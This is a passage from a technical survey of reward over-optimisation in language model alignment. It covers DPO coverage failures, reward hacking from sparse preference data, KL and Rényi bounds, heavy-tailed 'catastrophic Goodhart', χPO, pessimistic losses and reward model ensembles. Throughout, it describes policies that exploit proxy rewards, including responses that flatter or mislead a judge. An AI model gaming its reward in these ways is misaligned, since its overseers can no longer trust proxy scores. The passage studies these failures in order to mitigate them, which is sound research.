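| 0.731, 0.269, 0.0005 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.366, 0.134, 0.5 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 336 |
| 0.073, 0.027, 0.9 | 0.07 | 6.4 | 435 |

The all-policy coefficient is 1,000 because some policy could put all its probability on the third response, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful. The single-policy coefficient for $\pi^*$ is 1.5, but using it in the formula would give a bound of 0.64 for the last policy, whose regret is ten times that.

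Coverage is far worse than this for language models. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, the all-policy coefficient is at least $10^{30}$. Song and colleagues also consider a response that has zero probability under the reference policy. In that case, DPO can return a policy with infinite regret even if its reward estimates are accurate on every response the reference policy would generate.

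Rafailov and colleagues give an even simpler case. If the data contain two responses and one vote for each over the other, the DPO loss is as low for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on a third response as for one that splits its probability between the two. They then trained small networks on a single preference between two sequences of actions. Whether trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC, the networks gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

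RLHF is partly protected from this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. The last policy in the table is 5.9 nats from the reference, so RLHF would penalise it by 5.9 points, while the DPO loss doesn't penalise it at all. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the RLHF policy stays within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. The coefficient can still be very large, because the ratio can be large on a rare response even when the divergence is small.

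*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) derives bounds for DPO and RLHF when rewards and policies are linear in known features. The DPO bound depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy in the class, while the RLHF bound depends only on coverage of the policy one wants to match, provided that RLHF uses pessimism (discussed in a later section). The features help both methods because a response absent from the data may still be a mixture of features that the data cover.

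Song and colleagues tested the role of the KL penalty by adding one to DPO, computed on the policy's own responses. On the Reddit summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 nats and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the extra divergence under plain DPO came from responses the data didn't cover.

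Examples like the one in the table show that DPO's loss permits a bad policy, but they don't show that training would produce it. If the model stored a separate score for each response, a DPO step would raise the first response's score, lower the second's by the same amount and leave the third's unchanged. From the starting point in the example, this would make the third response less likely. The third response could become more likely only if the responses share parameters, as they do in any neural network and in the example of No, Never and Yes.

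### Two kinds of reward hacking from sparse data

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) raises this objection to some earlier negative results and avoids it by including the troublesome response in the data, but only rarely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is one point lower than another's still wins 27% of comparisons. This averages out over many comparisons, but if there is only one, the worse response may win and nothing else in the data will contradict that result.

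Rashidinejad and Tian use the term Type I reward hacking for cases where a poor response with little data looks better than it is. Suppose A is good and appears often, while C is bad and appears once, in a comparison with A that it happens to win. DPO treats this as a unanimous preference for C and keeps widening the margin. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that in some problems with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1, DPO, IPO and SimPO all fall more than 0.15 short of the best available policy at least 10% of the time. This holds for datasets of any size. The 10% is the product of 27% and 37%. A response expected once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so the rare response presumably gets rarer as the dataset grows.

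Type II reward hacking is the reverse, in which a good response with little data looks worse than it is. Here the initial model is already the best available policy and gives C, now the best response, a high probability. C appears in only one comparison in the preference data and happens to lose it. DPO then lowers C's probability sharply, leaving the model worse than it was before training. Rashidinejad and Tian prove a loss of more than 0.1, again at least 10% of the time. Unlike the reward model failures in the previous section, this can happen without any response having an inflated score.

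Type I and Type II need different remedies. Distrusting high scores based on little data helps with Type I. It does nothing for Type II, where the data wrongly make a good response look poor, because such methods are usually guaranteed only to match the best policy that the data cover well.

Staying close to the initial model prevents neither failure. In the policy class that Rashidinejad and Tian use, no response can be more than $e$ times as likely as another, so a policy that starts out uniform can move at most 0.12 nats from where it began. Both failures can still occur within that distance, which is tiny compared with those in the experiments above.

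## What a KL penalty guarantees and where it fails

Both of Rashidinejad and Tian's failures can occur within 0.12 nats of the starting policy, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee that training helps. A small divergence does limit how much expected reward can change if extreme rewards are rare enough under the reference policy.

### The square-root bound

The first section showed that the KL-regularised objective equals $\beta \log Z$ minus a term that is never negative. For any policy $\pi$, any reward $r$ and any $\beta > 0$, therefore,

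$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta K \le \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

where $K$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. This is the entropy inequality, also known as the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. Let $\mu$ be the average reward under the reference policy, and suppose the reward has Gaussian-like tails with scale $s$, meaning that for every $\lambda$

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}\big[e^{\lambda(r-\mu)}\big] \le \frac{\lambda^2 s^2}{2}.$$

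A Gaussian reward satisfies this exactly, with $s$ equal to its standard deviation. Setting $\lambda = 1/\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \le \beta K + \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

This holds for every $\beta$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $\beta = s/\sqrt{2K}$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$. The same argument with $-r$ in place of $r$ limits how far the reward can fall, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}[r]\big| \le s\sqrt{2K}.$$

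Mroueh uses this bound to explain why measured gains in proxy reward grow with the square root of the divergence, and notes that no training algorithm can exceed it. The bound can be nearly exact. Picking the best of 1,000 draws gives a policy 5.9 nats from the reference policy. At that divergence the bound allows a gain of 3.44 standard deviations, and the actual gain with Gaussian rewards is 3.24.

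The bound applies to any reward with such tails, including a true reward that nobody can compute. Capping the KL divergence therefore limits the harm that training can do, however bad the proxy is. But the bound is loose. At 10 nats, it allows the true reward to fall by up to 4.5 times its scale $s$. If the true reward runs from 0 to 1, $s$ is at most 0.5, and once the divergence reaches 2 nats the bound allows a fall across the whole range.

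Nor does the bound say whether the true reward rises or falls. Some information about direction comes from applying the bound to the error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the error has Gaussian-like tails with scale $s_e$, then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{proxy gain} - s_e\sqrt{2K}.$$

If the error scale is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 2 nats, a proxy gain above 1 proves that the true reward has improved. Estimating the error scale requires true rewards for a sample of reference responses, and even a large sample provides little information about the tails of the error distribution.

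Mroueh also derives an upper bound on the true gain, and this bound eventually falls. The main assumption is that the proxy overestimates the true reward by at least $\delta K^*$, where $\delta$ is a positive constant and $K^*$ is the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward at the same $\beta$. The true gain is then at most $s\sqrt{2K} - \delta K^*$. If $K$ and $K^*$ are equal, this has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-$n$ sampling. The bound falls because of the assumed overestimation, so the result doesn't explain why proxies overestimate.

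In practice, developers estimate $K$ from samples and clip extreme values, which adds error, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out. Plain DPO may not keep $K$ small, because its margins can grow without limit.

### How heavy tails break the bound

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. In that case, no finite scale $s$ satisfies the condition above, and a very small divergence can allow a very large change in expected reward.

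Suppose the chance that the proxy reward exceeds $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, which gives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Responses that score above 10,000 have a total probability of one in a trillion. Now raise that probability to 0.1% and scale down all other responses to make room. The divergence is

$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \log 0.999 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

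Responses above 10,000 score 15,000 on average, so the mean proxy reward rises by about 15. The mean of a Gaussian reward with the same standard deviation could rise by only 0.17. The gap grows as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Probability moved above it | KL (nats) | Rise in mean proxy reward | Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.17 |
| $10^8$ | 1 in a million | 0.00004 | 150 | 0.008 |
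| $10^{12}$ | 1 in a billion | 0.00000006 | 1,500 | 0.0003 |

This happens because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Raising an event's probability from $q$ to $p$ adds about $p\log(p/q)$ nats of divergence and about $pt$ in reward. With Gaussian tails, $\log(1/q)$ grows like $t^2$, so the penalty outweighs the gain at high rewards. With exponential tails, divergence and reward grow at the same rate. Here, $\log(1/q)$ is only $3\log t$, so the divergence per unit of reward falls towards zero.

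An estimate from samples could easily miss the change. In the first row, a batch of 100 responses has about a 90% chance of containing none that score above 10,000.

The same arithmetic applies to a true reward with a heavy lower tail. If one response in a trillion is a disaster that lowers the true reward by 10,000 or more, with the same tail as above, a policy 0.02 nats from the reference could lower the expected true reward by 15. The protection against harm therefore holds only if true losses are light-tailed, which a developer worried about rare disasters can't assume.

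### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turned this construction into theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward, which they call utility, and an error.

- Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, with a finite mean. Then some policy has an expected proxy reward above any chosen target and a divergence below any chosen positive number. The proof covers language models, where each token extends the text in a predictable way and the reward depends only on the finished text.
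- If the true reward is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence limits its expected value, and the change shrinks to zero as the divergence does.
- If the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward returns to its baseline.
- If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward of the KL-regularised optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

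The last result has a simple explanation. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and when the proxy is true reward plus error, this factor splits into one part for each. Under independence, the error's part does not affect the distribution of true reward. The policy has exactly the expected true reward it would have had with a perfect proxy and the same $\beta$, and the error only adds to its divergence. (The argument needs tails lighter than any exponential, because otherwise the objective has no finite maximum once $\beta$ is small.)

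Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic Goodhart, but training in this case achieves nothing rather than making the policy worse than the reference policy. In the first row of the table, if the true reward ranges from 0 to 1, its average can't change by more than 0.001.

The heavy-tailed theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Reinforcement learning trains on responses sampled from the policy, and a response with a probability of one in a trillion would almost never be sampled. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed $\beta$, the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might also raise the true reward. They are more worried about runs in which developers adjust $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a target. In those runs, the policy can keep raising the proxy reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and it may give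 up quality elsewhere to stay within the limit.

### Selecting for high scores

Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Both assume that true reward and error are independent. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to its baseline if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. The average grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit.

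For example, suppose half of all responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The proxy adds an independent error whose chance of exceeding $t$ is again $t^{-3}$. Of the responses that score above 2, 89% are good, but this falls to 58% above 10 and 51% above 100. A score of 100 requires an error of 99 on a good response or 100 on a bad one, and these are almost equally likely. The average true reward falls well below its peak, which counts as over-optimisation, but it never drops below the 0.5 that random choice would give.

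El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same rise and fall when the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extended the analysis to best-of-$n$ sampling with any bounded true reward. As $n$ grows, the true reward approaches its maximum with independent Gaussian error, levels off below the maximum with Laplace error, which has exponential tails, and eventually returns to its average with power-law error.

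In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui and colleagues found that the true reward declined under the heaviest-tailed errors at all six levels of correlation tested between proxy and true reward. A higher correlation only delayed and softened the decline. With a milder power law, the true reward was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory predicts an eventual fall. A true reward that rises throughout a test therefore doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

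### Tests for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a language model's output.

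Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340 nats. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 in expected reward. Ordinary selection of high-scoring responses gains far more reward for the same divergence.

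This is evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but it isn't conclusive. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and both models are small by current standards. Light-tailed scores also don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, though Kwa and colleagues consider exceptions unlikely.

### Bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed proxy reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If responses in the example above could score at most 10, moving 0.1% of the probability would raise the mean by less than 0.01.

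The cap must be low enough to matter. Every reward model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, but a cap of one million would leave the first row of the table almost unchanged. The cap must also apply to each response's score. If developers compress only the average reward into a fixed range, a policy can reach the top of that range through a few extreme scores while staying almost identical to the reference policy.

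Capping the reward has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for the size of very large gains or losses if its rewards were capped.

Bounds also don't prevent over-optimisation in general. In the three-response example of the first section, every reward was already between 0 and 1.

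### When the error depends on quality

The light-tailed guarantee assumes that the true reward and the error are independent, which is unlikely. If they were, good and bad responses would be equally prone to errors of any given size. But a response that flatters or misleads the judge has a high error for the same reason that it is bad. Kwa and colleagues accept that the assumption probably fails in practice, and they suspect that this is why Gao and colleagues measured a decline even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. They also consider that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavy-tailed errors.

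Correlation alone isn't enough to produce a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a true reward and an error that are jointly Gaussian, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. If both have a mean of zero, a response with proxy reward $m$ has an expected true reward of

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The slope is the same at every score, so selecting for higher proxy reward either always raises the expected true reward or always lowers it. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true reward has more variance than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, with $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the expected true reward by 0.25.

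A peak can appear when the spread of the error depends on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that, with Gaussian scores, best-of-$n$ sampling first helps and then hurts as $n$ grows if wrong answers have a lower average score than correct ones but a wider spread. The same happens under a KL penalty. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct, and scores have mean 1 and variance 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and variance 2 for wrong ones. The KL-regularised optimum then changes with $\beta$ as follows.

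| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 18% |

Here the true reward falls rather than merely failing to rise, even without heavy tails. Gui and colleagues prove a general version for best-of-$n$ sampling. If the error is Gaussian and its spread varies with the true reward, the true reward approaches the level with the widest error as $n$ grows. If the worst responses have the widest error, best-of-$n$ eventually does worse than picking at random.

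The problem can also arise when errors are unbiased. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard Gaussian true reward with an error that has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet the expected true reward falls from about 0.88 at a proxy score of 2 to about 0.45 at a score of 3. They give its limit at extreme scores as zero, but it works out at 1, because among responses with noisy scores, a higher true reward still makes an extreme score more likely. The example still supports their point, since independent error with the same variance would have let the expected true reward grow without limit.

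This dependence can do much more harm when the error is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting for the proxy eventually drives the true reward to minus infinity, although the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true reward. The error has heavier tails when the true reward is lower, so outcomes with low true reward dominate the highest proxy scores. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the true reward averages 1 and can't go below 0, and large errors tend to occur with low true rewards. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-2}$, keeping only outcomes with proxy scores above 100 cuts the average true reward to about 0.0001.

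Neither case contradicts the limit on harm. In the first, the divergence grows without bound as the true reward falls, and in the second, the selection is about 9 nats from the starting distribution.

Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in real data, using 13 learned reward models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the one task that involved writing Python programs, the top-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at the best of 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by the best of 32. Three others did worse than random choice from the start, including a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, which lost 16.5 points. The best of 32 is at most 2.5 nats from the reference policy, so a modest KL limit would not have ruled out these losses.

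### Rényi penalties

Capping the reward is one way to stop the proxy growing without limit at a small divergence. Another is to change how training measures divergence. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio itself, so the largest ratios largely determine the Rényi value. In the first row of the heavy-tail table, the high-scoring responses become a billion times more likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8 nats. In the next two rows, it rises to 27.6 and 41.4 while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

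Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a Rényi limit restores a bound for some heavy-tailed rewards. They assume that the chance of a proxy reward lying more than $t$ from its mean is at most about $e^{-(t/C)^\theta}$, where $C$ is a scale. Setting $\theta = 2$ gives Gaussian-like tails, $\theta = 1$ gives exponential tails and any smaller value gives heavy tails. Then

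$$\text{proxy gain} \le C\left(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) + c\big]^{1/\theta} + 2\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.5$, the bound grows with the square of the divergence.

No power law satisfies this condition for any $\theta$, because its tail is too heavy, so the theorem doesn't cover the $t^{-3}$ example. A chi-squared penalty, discussed in the next section, needs only a finite variance. The bound is also loose near the reference policy. At zero divergence the gain must be zero, but the bound allows a gain of more than $2C$.

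The theorem limits how much the proxy reward can be inflated, but it does not guarantee that the true reward improves. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so a Rényi limit of $K$ nats also enforces a KL limit of $K$ nats. The square-root bound therefore still limits the harm to a true reward with Gaussian-like tails, but a KL limit of $K$ nats alone gives the same protection.

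The optimal policy under a Rényi limit shows why the true reward can still fall. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to

$$\max(r - \tau, 0)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\tau$ is a cut-off that depends on the limit. This grows as a power of the reward, much more slowly than the exponential factor under a KL penalty, so extreme scores have less influence. But the policy still favours higher scores and drops every response below the cut-off. Loosening the limit raises the cut-off, and in the example with correct and wrong answers, nearly all of the highest scores belong to wrong ones.

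Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model. To give the scores heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

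A similar contrast appeared in a second experiment, which trained a policy to exploit a reward model with token sequences that didn't have to form meaningful text. In this experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model's weaknesses, and a different reward model supplied the gold reward.

Both experiments used $\beta = 1$ for every order. Because Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, the same coefficient imposes a stronger penalty at higher orders. The results could therefore partly reflect stronger regularisation, and a KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse.

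## Pessimism, ensembles and stronger penalties

KL and Rényi penalties grow as a policy moves away from the reference policy, even if the reward model is accurate on the responses the policy moves towards. Pessimism instead penalises uncertainty by scoring each response with a lower bound on its true reward. This bound is lower where data are scarce.

### Why a loose bound can protect

Let $r^*(y)$ be the true reward, let $\underline{r}(y)$ be a lower bound on it, and let $g = r^* - \underline{r} \ge 0$ be the gap. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest expected $\underline{r}$, then for any other policy $\pi$

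$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[g].$$

This is the earlier guarantee for the minimum of an upper bound, written for rewards. The right-hand side contains only the gap under $\pi$, the policy one hopes to match, so the bound can be arbitrarily loose on responses that a good policy doesn't need. Looseness there steers the optimiser back towards responses the data cover.

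For example, suppose the estimated reward of response A is 0.70, with an error of at most 0.05, and that of response B is 0.75, with an error of at most 0.40. Ordinary training picks B. The lower bounds are 0.65 and 0.35, so pessimistic training picks A. But B's true reward could be as high as 1.15, so pessimism can reject the better response, and it therefore doesn't prevent Type II reward hacking.

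The second inequality requires $\underline{r}$ to be a valid lower bound on the true reward of the responses that $\hat\pi$ produces. If $\underline{r}$ is too high for some response, optimisation will tend to find that response, as it would with an ordinary reward model.

### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build such a bound from a stronger penalty. They measure how well the reference policy covers a policy $\pi$ by

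$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

and maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,C(\pi)$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. The chi-squared divergence is $C(\pi) - 1$, or half that in the convention Huang and colleagues use.

A simplified version of their argument explains the choice. Suppose the reference policy wrote the responses in the preference data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of $\hat r$ on such responses, after a constant shift that makes the errors average zero. (Preference data can't determine that constant.) The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the error in a policy's expected reward to $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon}$, which is at most $\beta C(\pi) + \varepsilon/4\beta$ for any positive $\beta$. Therefore

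$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,C(\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon}{4\beta} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*].$$

The last term on the left is the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised reward maximises a lower bound on the true expected reward. With the best choice of $\beta$, the shortfall against a target policy $\pi^*$ is at most $2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon}$. The only coverage term in the bound is the target's, so this is a single-policy guarantee.

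KL divergence can't replace $C(\pi)$ in this argument, because a policy with a tiny KL divergence can have enormous $C$. The tail shift in the previous section raised a set of responses from a probability of one in a trillion to one in a thousand, at a cost of 0.02 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about

$$\frac{0.001^2}{10^{-12}} = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Even with $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is 1,000, while the gain in proxy reward is only 15. More generally, if the proxy reward has standard deviation $s$ under the reference policy, its mean can rise by at most $s\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$. This bound holds for any reward with a finite variance, including the power-law example that the Rényi theorem didn't cover.

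### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues turn the penalty into a DPO-style loss called χPO. It replaces the logarithm in the DPO margin with $\phi(z) = z + \log z$:

$$m = \beta\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)}\right) - \phi\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The loss also clips this margin to a fixed range. The new term $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the step that turns rewards into probability ratios fails there. A small KL penalty keeps every probability positive, and its weight hardly affects the theory.

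When a response has become less likely, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves like DPO. When a response has become 1,000 times more likely, its implicit reward is $1{,}007\beta$, compared with $6.9\beta$ under DPO, so only a far higher reward justifies the increase. If rewards span a range $R$, the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by at most $1 + R/\beta$, compared with up to $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

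Huang and colleagues give an example with a safe response worth 0.5, which the reference policy produces half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.0005 each. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which is which. All other responses are worth 0. About 14% of datasets of 1,000 pairs contain neither rare response. If this happens and the fitted reward model swaps the rewards of the two rare responses, both methods start from the same wrong rewards.

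| $\beta$ | DPO: probability of the overrated response | DPO: expected true reward | χPO: probability of the overrated response | χPO: expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2% | 0.49 |

DPO does slightly better than χPO at the largest $\beta$, where χPO stays too close to the reference policy. At smaller values, DPO collapses but χPO doesn't. The main benefit of χPO in this example is that it is less sensitive to the choice of $\beta$. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no value of $\beta$ works for DPO.

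### What the χPO guarantee needs

The full theorem bounds the shortfall against any policy $\pi^*$, up to a constant, by

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. $V$ is the largest difference between the implicit rewards of any two responses, under any policy in the class. The theorem also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a class that contains the optimal policy. Reaching this rate requires a $\beta$ tuned to $C(\pi^*)$, which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge, $C(\pi^*)$ replaces its square root.

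χPO's protection depends largely on the limit $V$. In the earlier example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the third has a reference probability of 0.001 and never appears in the data. With $\beta = 1$, the χPO loss is the same for a policy with probabilities 0.62, 0.38 and 0.001 as for one with 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, so the loss alone doesn't rule out the second policy, and neither does DPO's. But under χPO the second policy gives the third response an implicit reward of over 900, so a policy class with a modest $V$ excludes it. If $V = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, no policy in the class can give the third response a probability above 2.1%, whereas the same limit on DPO's implicit rewards would allow almost 100%.

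A policy class built from bounded reward functions satisfies the limit automatically, but a language model may not. Clipping the margin inside the loss doesn't enforce the limit, because the loss is computed only on responses in the dataset. If implicit rewards can grow very large on other responses, $V$ grows with them and the guarantee becomes vacuous.

The argument also fails if the data came from a model other than the reference policy. Barla and colleagues tested this with three responses. The best one made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.00025 under the reference policy. χPO's penalty measures coverage by the reference policy, which here did not reflect coverage by the data, so χPO treated the best response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response.

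Single-policy coverage is a strong requirement even when every assumption holds. The number of pairs required grows in proportion to $C(\pi^*)$, and $C(\pi)$ is at least $e^K$ for a policy $K$ nats from the reference. A policy that matches best-of-1,000 sampling has a $C$ of about 500. Song and colleagues measured a distance of 44.9 nats for plain DPO, and at that distance $C$ is above $10^{19}$. The theorem is therefore informative only about targets within a few nats of the reference policy.

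### A supervised term as pessimism

A simpler change is to supplement the DPO loss with an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive the supervised loss from a game against an adversary who chooses the reward function.

1. The policy maximises its regularised reward, and the adversary picks the reward function $r$ that makes the policy look worst while still fitting the data:
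$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rm base}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\big) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$
Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the reward model's loss on the preference pairs and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The average over a baseline policy is there because preferences reveal only differences in reward.
2. Swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is now the familiar closed form, and its regularised reward is $\beta\log Z$.
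3. Write $r$ in terms of that policy, as in the derivation of DPO. The $\log Z$ terms cancel and, up to a constant, the objective becomes
$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim{\rm base}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

With the preferred responses as the baseline, the second term is the supervised loss. Before the substitution, it was $\beta\log Z$ minus the baseline's reward, which is how much a policy could gain over the baseline according to the reward function. Minimising it rules out reward functions that imply large gains without support from the data.

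Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single comparison in which response A beats response B and a worthless response C never appears. The DPO loss doesn't limit C's probability, but the supervised term is lowest when A has all the probability.

Their guarantee requires that the data cover the target policy and that the true reward function belong to the class considered. The crucial assumption, which permits the swap in step 2, is that averaging two reward functions in the class gives another that is at least as good for the adversary. Language models don't generally satisfy this assumption, and Huang and colleagues prove that without it the single-policy guarantee can fail.

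Their four-response example shows why. The class contains only two reward functions, one for each guess about the rare responses. By symmetry, the supervised term has the same value under both, so it can't help choose between them. If the class also contained their average, which assigns 0.5 to both rare responses, the term would favour that average, and optimisation would not push the policy towards either response.

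In experiments on two 7-billion-parameter models, adding the supervised term kept the probability of preferred responses much higher than plain DPO did, but this is weak evidence of better quality because the term directly trains for it. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers above DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, with 150 comparisons per model, too few to rule out an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.15% to 23.28% for the first model and from 15.36% to 15.51% for the second.

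### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to find where a reward model is unreliable is to train several and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues with groups of five proxies. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They also ran versions with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human raters.

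In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither of the two cautious scores led to over-optimisation. The mean score did so when labels were noisy, because one member that badly overrates a response can pull up the average. With PPO, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

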